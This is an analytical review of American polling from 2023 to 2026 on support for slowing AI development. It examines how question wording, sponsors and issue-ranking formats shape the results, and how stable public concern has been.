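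Other pollsters have asked whether people would support American caution even if China might gain from it. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

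Voters who identify with President Trump's MAGA movement are one of the few groups in which there is no majority for caution when the question sets AI safety against beating China. In *Poll* (2026), a Politico story from May, Trump voters in the movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, between making AI safe and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety even if China developed AI faster.

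Mentioning China in a question may influence people partly because many don't know which country is ahead in AI. In June 2026, 36% of adults thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was and a third weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think China is the leader in developing AI* (2026). In an industry poll seven months earlier, 48% of registered voters had named the United States as the leader and 25% had named China. It seems more likely that many people had no settled view of who was ahead than that opinion changed that much. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans do care strongly about keeping an edge over China.

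Mentioning harm to innovation has a similar but milder effect. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland research center CISSM, reports that people were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favored all five domestic proposals in the survey.

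Support tends to be weaker when slowing things down is the stated goal. Navigator Research gave people an argument for building more data centers that cited jobs, growth and competition with China, then tested replies to it. A reply about protecting consumers from higher costs and environmental damage appealed to people more than one aimed only at slowing or stopping construction.

Most of the drawbacks in these questions are national and rather abstract. Hardly anyone would expect to notice if America's lead in AI shrank a little. A pollster who said a slowdown would reduce people's retirement savings, or delay a cancer drug by three years, might find less support. Pollsters could also make the drawbacks of speed more personal, for example by mentioning the respondent's own job.

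### Terms that people understand differently

Even "AI" means different things to different people. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a repeat of an earlier poll with 500 adults, followed by interviews which showed that they had not all been judging the same technology. A pollster's description of AI can also affect the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of adults expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Elsey and Moss found that 48% did. They think Monmouth's description could have brought hostile machines to mind, but it may not explain the whole gap, because their own poll offered more answer options for degrees of good and harm.

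Some changes of vocabulary matter little, however. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared people's views before and after they read several pages of articles about AI. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while others read the same passage with "the mechanisms behind them" instead. The change in wording made little or no difference to their views on losing control of AI or on its effect on society. A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially. Pollsters should therefore probably worry more about the arguments and facts in a question than about whether it makes AI sound human.

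"Superintelligence" is harder to ask about because people have to imagine it. Pollsters usually define it as AI smarter than humans, but AI Impacts found three surveys from 2023 in which 6%, 10% and 22% of people said AI was already smarter than humans. To those people, a ban on building AI smarter than humans could mean a ban on products they were already using. Answers to questions about risk also vary widely. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another.

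Answers also depend on the time frame in the question. When YouGov asked in 2023 whether AI might end the human race, without giving a date, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. Elsey and Moss found that 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and only 9% within 10. Someone among the 44% could reasonably support a ban on superintelligence some day but see no need for a pause now.

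"Slow down" may be the vaguest term, and pollsters rarely say what it would involve. This probably raises support, because each respondent can imagine a version they like. Support for any specific version would then be lower, as happens with many broad political goals.

### Polls with a sponsor

Critics accuse some AI polls of manufacturing results, which is a stronger charge than careless wording. Langer Research, a polling firm, warns that loaded questions can lead to "manufactured data". ITIF, a technology policy think tank, makes that charge against the March 2026 Blue Rose Research survey in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It objects that Blue Rose made people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. Blue Rose also described the economy as "already rigged for the elite" and counted the 64% who agreed as a finding. It later tested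 a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF says has no credible basis.

These are good objections to those questions, but they apply much less to Blue Rose's question about the pace of AI, which offered a middle answer and a "not sure" option. On that question, 57% answered "too fast", the lowest share in the main 2026 polls on pace. One would expect a higher share from a firm trying to manufacture alarm. ITIF also accepts that public anxieties about AI are real.

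Industry groups can use the same methods. The trade group TechNet commissioned a poll of 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 and announced that 75% wanted a single national policy on AI. The only other choice was "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". There was no "don't know" option, although up to 22% chose one on other policy questions in the survey. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) shows that 71% chose a national policy when they first saw the question. Respondents then read more than a dozen items, most about the dangers of conflicting state laws, before answering it again. Support rose by only 4 points, so the wording of the question probably mattered more than the arguments.

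In the same month, the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, released a YouGov poll that seemed to show the opposite. According to EIN Presswire (2025), 57% opposed letting Congress use a military spending bill to block state AI regulation, and 19% supported it. The mention of a military bill may have caused some of that opposition.

Both results could be accurate. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, half of voters wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passed a law, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would stop states from regulating it. A voter in the first group could choose a national policy in TechNet's poll and oppose blocking the states in the other poll, because each sponsor asked only about the part of that position that suited it.

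Respondents don't always see the bias a critic would expect. Institute for Family Studies (2026) says it tried to make another survey as neutral as possible, but several people complained that it favored the AI industry. The complaints don't prove that the questions were fair, since people with strong views often think a neutral question is slanted against them.

TechNet did not ask whether AI should slow down, so its poll can't show whether advocates have manufactured support for a slowdown. Better evidence comes from polls whose sponsors would have preferred a different result. America's New Majority Project set out to show that the Chinese threat weakens support for limits on AI, but respondents still favored limits by 50% to 33%. Gallup's poll with a partner that wants the United States to lead in AI also found a majority in favor of caution, as did polls by Pew and AP-NORC, which have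 no stake in a slowdown.

Far more Americans want AI to go slower than want it to go faster, whichever pollster asks, so the wording of the questions doesn't create that preference. But it does inflate many of the headline numbers. Figures near 80% mostly come from questions that offer no middle answer or mention no downside, and a more realistic figure for the view that AI is moving too fast is about 60%. The most neutral question of 2023 suggests that about half supported a pause and a quarter opposed it. Majority support for slowing AI rather than keeping the current pace is the least secure finding, because only a third chose slowing when Public First offered both options.

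## Where does AI rank among voters' concerns, and why so low?

AI ranks near the bottom when Americans name the most important problem, but many more call it important when pollsters ask about each issue separately. In the autumn of 2026, about 1% named technology as the country's most important problem, while 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The low rank probably has several causes. The best supported is that few people have personally felt serious harm from AI.

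### Naming a problem without a list

Gallup asks people, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts their answers into categories. The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series put it at 1% in August and September 2026 and below 0.5% from May to July. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the high cost of living.

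The technology figures are based on very few people's answers. In July, about 3 of the 1,200 people Gallup interviewed gave an answer in that category, and even 1% would be only 12 people. Two months in a row at 1% could reflect a small real rise since July or just chance. The category can also include complaints about phones or social media, so AI's own share may be lower. AI Impacts found that fewer than 1% of people called AI the most important issue in 2023, so three years of rapid progress and heavy news coverage have hardly changed the result.

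Some people who worry about AI may give answers that Gallup counts in other categories. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may say "jobs", someone who blames a data center for a high electricity bill may say "prices", and a parent who distrusts chatbots may say "children". But from January to September 2026, no more than 3% of respondents named unemployment in any month, and no more than 1% named children's needs. Even if all of them had AI in mind, adding them to the technology category would bring it to only about 4% in any month. More could be among the 8% to 16% who named high prices, but most of those people were presumably thinking of groceries, rent or fuel.

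The political scientist Christopher Wlezien has criticized the question for confusing how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it is at the moment. Gallup's figures on the economy illustrate the difference. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% named an economic problem and only 7% rated economic conditions as excellent or good. In January 2020, only 10% named an economic problem and 62% rated conditions as excellent or good. Voters presumably still cared about the economy in 2020, but it was going well.

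The word "today" in Gallup's question matters for the same reason. Someone who expects AI to cause a disaster in ten years can truthfully answer "prices". The 1% is a reasonable estimate of how many people think technology is already the country's worst problem, but not of how many care about AI.

### Choosing and ranking

Slightly more people name AI when they can choose more than one top issue. In The Argument magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6% put AI among their top two issues, although 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

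A quarter of all voters expected AI to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two issues, so only about 2% both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. About 1 in 14 of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with about 1 in 18 of other voters. These fractions are rough because the published figures are rounded, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to make surprisingly little difference to how a voter ranks it. Perhaps many of these people think extinction is a long way off, or gave an answer they don't take very seriously.

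Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but found it rising faster than any other, a result that circulated in the spring of 2026. Another of the firm's slide decks from that March, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), ranked AI 30th of 40. The firm used maxdiff, a method in which people typically see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important. A statistical model combines their choices into a single ranking. Because people have to choose every time, they can't rate every issue as important.

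Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI had overtaken child care, gas prices, guns, climate change and abortion, and calls it a bigger election issue than the last three. But the pollster, Blue Rose, had asked about the most important issue facing America, not about votes, and 28 issues still ranked above AI. AI's rank also depends on how finely the pollster divides the list. It would be higher with a single entry for the economy than with separate entries for prices, wages, taxes and jobs.

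ITIF calls the first deck a Democratic messaging document because its last slide is about which messages on AI increase support for Democrats. This is a reason to be careful with the firm's interpretation, but a weaker reason to doubt the ranking, since a firm trying to persuade Democrats to take up AI as an issue would be unlikely to want it to rank 29th.

Pollsters can also leave AI off their lists of issues. Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) lists eight issues that likely voters chose as the most important for their vote. AI is not among them, and the eight account for 95% of the answers.

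Question format matters less for the top-ranked issues. Economic issues come first whether people pick from a list or answer in their own words, according to Napolitan News Service (2026), which surveyed 2,000 registered voters in May.

### Rating each issue separately

In October 2026, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults about the most important issues for their vote. Thirty-five percent included AI, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The figures total 337%, so respondents included more than three of these issues on average.

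AI ranks even higher when pollsters ask how worried people are. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 56% about gas prices, 44% about people being unable to find work, and 18% about the stock market.

The highest ratings are for particular goals. Roughly 80% of people rated keeping AI under human control as important, and Labow reports that the figure was similar in both parties. In another September poll, 91% considered AI guardrails important. Few people would call human control unimportant, so these ratings show more about which goals people accept than about how much attention they pay to AI.

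The results differ mainly because an open-ended question makes voters choose between issues, while a rating lets them call several issues important. Suppose 100 voters rate issues from 0 to 10, and all of them give AI a 7, health care an 8 and living costs a 9. A pollster who counts any score of 7 or more as "very important" will accurately report that 100% find AI very important, even though none of the same voters, with the same views, would name AI as the single most important issue.

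Open-ended questions also require people to think of AI without a reminder. Ratings have a weakness too, because some people call nearly everything important. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats gave most issues higher ratings than Republicans did in Gallup's October poll.

| Format | Poll | Result for AI | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, open-ended | Gallup, Sept. 2026 | 1%, technology of any kind | Government 30%, living costs 13% |
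| Top two issues | The Argument, May–June 2026, in Jain | 6% | – |
| Ranking by repeated choices | Blue Rose Research, spring 2026 | 29th of 39 | – |
| Most important issues for vote, several allowed | AP-NORC, Oct. 2026, in EconoTimes | 35% | Economy 85%, Iran war 64% |
| Concern about each economic issue | Pew, July 2026, in Daniller and colleagues | 49% very concerned | Gas prices 56%, stock market 18% |
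| Importance of each goal for AI policy | AP-NORC, Sept. 2026, in Labow | About 80% for human control | About 80% for protecting workers |

### AI and other dangers

Surveys have also compared AI with other threats instead of everyday political issues, and AI Impacts reports that people were more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics than about AI. But when asked about AI by itself in 2023, most people agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

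By September 2026, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents rated their concern about AI and did not rank it against other threats, so the result doesn't show whether AI has overtaken nuclear war as a concern. The university's Brian O'Neill said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

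### Competition from the economy and national politics

AI had strong competition for voters' attention in 2026. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters that October called the economy very important to their vote. About 8 in 10 told AP-NORC that lowering the cost of living should be one of the next Congress's highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 said the same about ending the war with Iran (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

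National politics also takes up an unusual amount of Americans' attention. In 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries about their country's most important problem, and politics came first in only nine, including the United States, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

One problem can push another out of people's answers. Between January and July 2020, the share of Americans who rated economic conditions as excellent or good fell from 62% to 29% in Gallup's polls, yet the share who named an economic problem went from 10% to 9%. The pandemic and that summer's protests over policing had presumably taken the economy's place. Other problems can displace AI in the same way.

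But competition from a few big problems doesn't explain why AI ranks 29th, below many issues that faced the same competition. It explains only why AI isn't near the top. People can also give Gallup more than one answer, and many do.

AI also didn't gain when economic worries eased. In February 2026, mentions of economic problems were at 25%, their lowest for the year, and mentions of technology were below 0.5%. In August, economic mentions reached 38% and technology was at 1%. This is weak evidence that people who stop worrying about the economy don't turn to AI next, because the numbers for technology are so small and immigration had risen to 20% in February.

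### Harms that feel distant

People seem to worry more about what AI will do to the country than about what it will do to them. In March 2026, Blue Rose found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and 77% that entire industries would disappear faster than new ones appeared. Fewer, 56%, were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year.

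Even 56% may be too high. Only 52% were concerned about someone in the family losing a job for any reason, which includes losing it to AI. Mentioning AI apparently makes some people more worried.

Jain argues that danger from AI will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. The evidence is the magazine's poll, which found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers had the most exposure to AI. This fits the argument, but the poll result reflects what all voters think about those industries. Stronger evidence would be that software engineers and factory workers rank AI higher among their concerns than other people do.

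Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), based on a survey of 107 countries, concludes that people's daily experiences and perceptions shape national concerns more than external indicators alone. As gas prices rose in the United States, for example, the share of adults who were very concerned about them grew from 34% in January 2026 to 56% in July.

The news in September 2026 was another, weaker test. The heads of leading AI companies endorsed a slowdown, and Trump called fears about AI a hoax. About four weeks later, AI was still far behind the economy, health care and the war in AP-NORC's poll on the most important issues for people's vote. The poll doesn't show whether AI had gained ground, but frightening news had not made it as important to voters as those issues. That is what we would expect if people need to feel the harm themselves, but it is also consistent with the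 war and high prices drawing attention away from AI.

Distance can't be the whole explanation, because people often name problems that don't affect them personally. In July 2026, 24% of Republicans told Gallup that immigration was the most important problem, compared with 5% of Democrats. Republicans were unlikely to be five times as likely to be personally affected by immigration. Many of them had probably come to see it as a national emergency because of years of argument between the parties.

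### Parties that look alike on AI

If partisan argument can do that for immigration, perhaps AI ranks low because the parties don't clearly disagree about it. In September 2026, 23% of adults told AP-NORC they trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In July, 51% told Pew they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

Neither party had a clear lead even among people who picked one. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times and Siena poll had Republicans ahead on AI by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. Together, the two parties got 82% in that poll, compared with 44% in AP-NORC's, so a lot of people will name a party they don't much trust on AI.

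The parties were nearly tied nationally, but the results differed widely by age. Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 points among those under 30. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led.

These results don't prove that the lack of a party difference keeps AI low among voters' concerns, because an issue can rank high when neither party has a clear lead on it, or low when one does. In Pew's July survey, 37% agreed with the Democrats on economic policy and 36% with the Republicans, yet the economy was the top issue. Democrats had a 14-point lead on environmental policy, but only 1% told Gallup that the environment was the most important problem.

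A better version of the explanation is that voters don't know what either party would do about AI. Rothschild describes the parties' positions as frequently shifting. Trump wanted to develop AI as fast as possible, other Republicans took more nuanced views, and Democrats called the issue urgent without agreeing on what to do. A voter who can't tell the parties apart on AI has no reason to base a vote on it. That would help explain why AI has little influence on votes, but it is less helpful in explaining why people don't think of AI when Gallup asks about the country's problems. People can name a problem without trusting either party, and the most common answer is a complaint about the government.

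### Few candidates talking about it

People might also overlook AI because candidates seldom mention it. Some candidates did campaign on data centers in 2026. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran an advertisement calling Senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers", according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-center construction was extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran, EconoTimes reports. But people who object to a nearby data center may have no opinion on how fast AI should develop, so campaigns like Brown's don't show what would happen if candidates campaigned for a slowdown.

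Politicians may also stay quiet because voters rank AI so low. In a spring 2026 survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% expected this of inflation and the cost of living. Staff who believe that are unlikely to advise a candidate to spend money on AI advertisements, so fewer voters hear about the issue and it remains a low priority.

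Blue Rose's research suggests that Democrats were missing an opportunity. The firm tested more than 1,000 videos between January 2025 and March 2026 and reported that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. But it measured the effect in a survey, right after people watched a video. In a real campaign, the effect could fade within weeks, and opponents would reply.

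### How to tell the explanations apart

All four explanations predict that AI will rank low, so pollsters can't tell which is right by repeating the same questions, but a few new ones could help.

To test whether bigger problems crowd out AI, a pollster could ask a random half of the sample to name the most important problem apart from the economy, the war and the government. A jump in mentions of AI from 1% to 10% would mean those problems had been crowding it out, while a rise to only 2% would mean something else was keeping it low. The pollster could also allow more answers. In December 2025, people could name up to five priorities for the government, and about 7 in 10 mentioned an economic issue, according to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025). Repeating that poll would show whether people mention AI once they have mentioned prices.

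The best test of distance would follow the same people for several years and record when AI affects them. If experience matters most, AI should become more important to people who lose work to it, but not to similar people who keep their jobs. The study would need answers from before the layoffs, because people who already disliked AI might be more likely to blame it for losing their jobs.

To test whether AI ranks low because the parties don't differ on it, researchers could describe the two candidates' positions on AI to one random group of voters and give another group equally detailed information about AI that doesn't mention candidates. If AI became more important only to the first group, the lack of a difference between the parties would help explain its low ranking. If its importance rose equally in both groups, voters had just needed to hear more about AI.

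The effect of campaigning is harder to study because candidates advertise where they think voters already care. Comparing districts with and without AI advertisements would therefore exaggerate the effect. A campaign could avoid this problem by choosing at random where to advertise, and pollsters could then ask people in both groups of areas to name their main issue.

### Is AI like climate change?

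Many people have long worried about climate change but ranked it low among their concerns, as they do with AI. In September 2026, 1% of Gallup's respondents named the environment, pollution or climate change as the most important problem, the same share as named technology. When Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters for the most important issue in the midterms, 2% chose climate change and 48% chose the economy. But in Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026* (2025), which let people select several issues, 44% of adults said they considered climate and the environment when voting, compared with 72% for inflation.

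The share of people who pick AI as an issue rises in much the same way as the questions become less demanding, from 1% in the open-ended question to 6% when people name their top two issues and 35% when they can choose freely. The polls differ too much for an exact comparison, but the similarity suggests that much of the gap between how much people worry about AI and how low they rank it is not unique to AI. It also counts against the explanations that AI ranks low because it is new or because the parties are hard to tell apart on it, since neither is true of climate change.

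However, climate change is much more partisan than AI. Democrats have a 14-point lead on environmental policy, and neither party has a similar lead on AI. Even within AI policy, Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want AI kept under human control, but differed more on whether the government should prioritize minimizing environmental harm. Advocates of a slowdown can therefore hope to win over both parties. If one party adopted the cause, AI might matter more to that party's voters, but a slowdown might lose support among the other's. The climate figures also give little reason to think AI would move far up voters' list of concerns.

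Some climate policies raise the price of fuel or electricity, which households notice. The main drawbacks of an AI slowdown would be delays to new products and medical advances, which most people would find harder to see. That could make limits on AI easier to defend than those climate policies, although people with jobs or savings in the industry would notice the effects sooner.

AI's position is also changing faster. In 2023, people were more concerned about climate change than about AI, but by spring 2026 AI had passed climate change in Blue Rose's ranking. The two results come from different kinds of questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

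Damage from climate change mostly builds up over decades, but an AI disaster could happen in a day, in which case gun policy might be a better comparison. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of voters told Gallup that gun policy was extremely important to their vote, tying it with the economy as the top issue. Congress passed a gun law that same month. By October, the figure had fallen 17 points. If AI followed that pattern, advocates of a slowdown might have only a few months of high public attention to get a law passed.

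## How strong and how stable is the support?

About 4 in 10 Americans strongly favor a pause or say they are very concerned about AI, while about 1 in 20 strongly oppose a pause. National concern has held steady or risen since 2023, depending on the question. But few people have acted on their views in measurable ways, and Democrats and Republicans seem to have moved in opposite directions.

### Strong and lukewarm supporters

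In the summer of 2025, 36% of adults told Verasight that they strongly favored a temporary pause, and 31% somewhat favored it. About 5% strongly opposed it. The pattern was similar in YouGov's April 2023 poll, with 41% strongly in favor and 4% strongly against. In both polls, more than half of supporters felt strongly, compared with fewer than a third of opponents.

These polls show no sign of a small, committed group of ordinary voters against a pause, which could outweigh a large but lukewarm group in favor. The people most committed to fast development probably work in the industry or in politics, and there are too few of them to show up in a national sample.

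Other questions about strength of feeling also give figures near 40%. In March 2026, 38% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very concerned about AI, and 6% were very excited about it. Balara reports that two months later, 40% of voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. These may not be the same people, and someone can be very concerned about AI without wanting a pause.

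In a Quinnipiac poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also far more excited about AI (44% to 12%), so knowing more seems to go with stronger feelings of both kinds.

Few people with strong views on AI treat it as a priority. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put it among their top two issues. Even if all of them strongly supported caution, they would make up only about 1 in 7 of caution's strong supporters.

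### What would people give up?

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development to keep safety rules. Vigers and Lall report that 88% of Democrats took that position in Gallup's 2025 survey, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

Only 12% of those respondents said the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, while 34% said it was keeping pace and 22% said it was falling behind. Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. By that standard, many respondents were accepting a delay that they thought the country's lead was too small to allow. They may have done so knowingly or may not have connected the two questions.

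The public may be less willing to give up economic growth than a lead over China. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, most adults said growing the economy should be a highly important goal of AI policy. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly under half about competing with China. All three goals ranked below keeping AI under human control, but respondents did not have to choose among the goals.

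In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between invented policies that differ in several ways at once. In December 2025 they showed pairs of proposals for regulating AI to 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Before choosing, respondents read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks.

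On average, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 points more often than those aimed at innovation, about 56% of the time compared with 44%. These figures understate the preference if some pairs contained two proposals with the same aim, as is usual in such experiments. If half the pairs did, people chose safety about 62% of the time when the aims differed. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, so its figure was probably higher, but the average is still well below Gallup's 80%. Support for safety seems less one-sided when people have to weigh it alongside other features of a policy.

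Many Americans may also not see a slowdown as a sacrifice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys from that year, which asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. For the economy, 19% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one. The figures for household utility costs were 14% and 38%.

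People who expect AI to raise their electricity bills and shrink the job market see little to lose by slowing it down. Their support could weaken if AI began to make them visibly better off. People already expect the most from AI in medicine, so the most persuasive argument against a slowdown may be that it would delay treatments.

### What people do about it

Many people say they would act on their views about AI. In January 2024, 76% of voters told the AI Policy Institute they would prefer a local candidate who supported regulating AI because of its risks, according to Public Citizen. But a voter who sincerely gives that answer can still vote for the other candidate because of prices, abortion or party.

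Signatures are the easiest action to count. The October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence gathered more than 50,000 signatures that autumn. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, which represents over 170 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults. Even if every signatory were an American adult, there would be about one signature for every 3,500 people who held that view.

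Most of those 170 million people had probably never heard of the statement, so the low number may reflect weak organizing as much as weak commitment. Signing is also free and takes only a minute, so a signature doesn't prove much commitment. Donations, letters to Congress and days spent at protests would be better evidence, but Annenberg's two surveys included no questions about them, although they covered AI in some detail. The share of people who have done something to slow AI is therefore much less certain than the share who would like it slowed.

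### Using AI while wanting it slowed

People who want AI slowed often use it themselves, which might suggest they don't mean what they say. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of adults used chatbots by February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The share who used ChatGPT had grown from 18% in 2023 to 44%.

People can use today's AI and still want the next models to arrive later, just as someone can drive to work every day and want lower speed limits. The main proposals for a pause would leave existing chatbots in place. One person who stops using a chatbot doesn't noticeably slow the industry, and may fall behind colleagues who keep using theirs. Heavy use does show that people value some of what they already have, and a slowdown that took it away would probably be much less popular.

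Frequent users are more optimistic about AI than other people, but most of them still want more regulation. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 29% of the heaviest users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. The gap was much smaller on regulation, where 63% of the heaviest users and 71% of non-users said the government had done too little.

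YouGov (2025) reports a similar difference in optimism. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27% expected a negative one. YouGov (2026) found that in March 2026, 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never tried it expected mostly or entirely negative effects.

The share of adults who used chatbots rose by about half between 2024 and 2026, but concern about AI in Pew's surveys was no lower in 2026 than in 2024. If using AI made people like it, concern should have fallen. People who already liked AI may have been the first to use it, or bad news may have offset good experiences.

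Annenberg found that the share of adults using AI almost every day fell from 22% in late winter 2026 to 16% that summer. It fell in every age group, so school holidays can't fully explain the drop. The survey doesn't show whether anyone cut back because they disapproved of AI.

### Trends since 2023

The longest-running poll questions measure concern about AI, not support for slowing it. They are still useful because if concern collapsed, support for a slowdown would probably fall too.

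Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer. It has stayed within two points of that level since. So opinion about AI can change quickly, but Pew has recorded only one such change.

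Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good fell and then rose again. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that views of AI had become more negative on most of the questions it first asked in April 2025.

| Repeated question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
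| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | – | 34% (Dec.) | 47% (June) | – |
| Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | – | – | 44% | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University: government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | – | – | 69% | 74% |
| Quinnipiac University: workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 24% | – | 21% | 30% |
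| Gottfried and colleagues: little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | – | 62% | – | 67% |

Pew's and Gallup's series had both fallen by 2025, Gallup's much further, and returned to about their 2023 levels in 2026. Most of Quinnipiac's questions show only a rise, perhaps because they cover just the second half of that period. Results for its question about workers' own jobs, which goes back to 2023, also fell before rising.

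The change in YouGov's polls looks more lasting. Negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in the three years to May 2026, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). YouGov also recorded 34% in December 2024. If that figure comes from the same question, nearly all of the increase happened after that date.

Part of the recent rise came from people who previously had no opinion. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives grew by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by 4 and the share without an opinion fell by 7.

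Support for regulation has risen too. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up 6 points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But only a minority of voters are confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the share at 39% in 2023 and 36% in 2026. This 3-point drop could easily be due to chance, though the article describes it as growing doubt.

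### Steady totals and changing people

Pew's total stayed steady because large, opposite changes in two age groups largely canceled out. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Some people changed age groups in those three years, but too few to explain swings of 12 or 13 points.

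Gallup recorded the same shift among young adults. The share of people under 30 who said AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Young people started out less worried than older people but have largely caught up.

People within an age group can also switch sides in equal numbers, leaving the group's overall support unchanged. Only repeat interviews with the same people, like Converse's, can reveal this. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 adults about AI between mid-February and mid-March 2026 and again between mid-June and mid-July.

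Annenberg reports how closely people's two answers matched as a correlation, where 1 means that the first answers perfectly predicted the second and 0 means that they didn't help predict them at all. People were about as consistent in their opinions of AI's expected impact on the country (0.64) as in their reports of how often they had used AI in the past month (0.66). They were less consistent about how much they had heard about AI (0.56).

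These answers also look steadier than the ones Converse studied. He typically found that 13 people in 20 stayed on the same side. If the two sides were equally popular, that would be a correlation of 0.3, and Annenberg's 0.64 would mean that about 16 in 20 stayed. The comparison is rough because Annenberg used a five-point scale and waited four months instead of two years. It also left about 150 people out of the calculation, apparently because at least once they weren't sure or didn't answer, and they were the most likely to have no real view.

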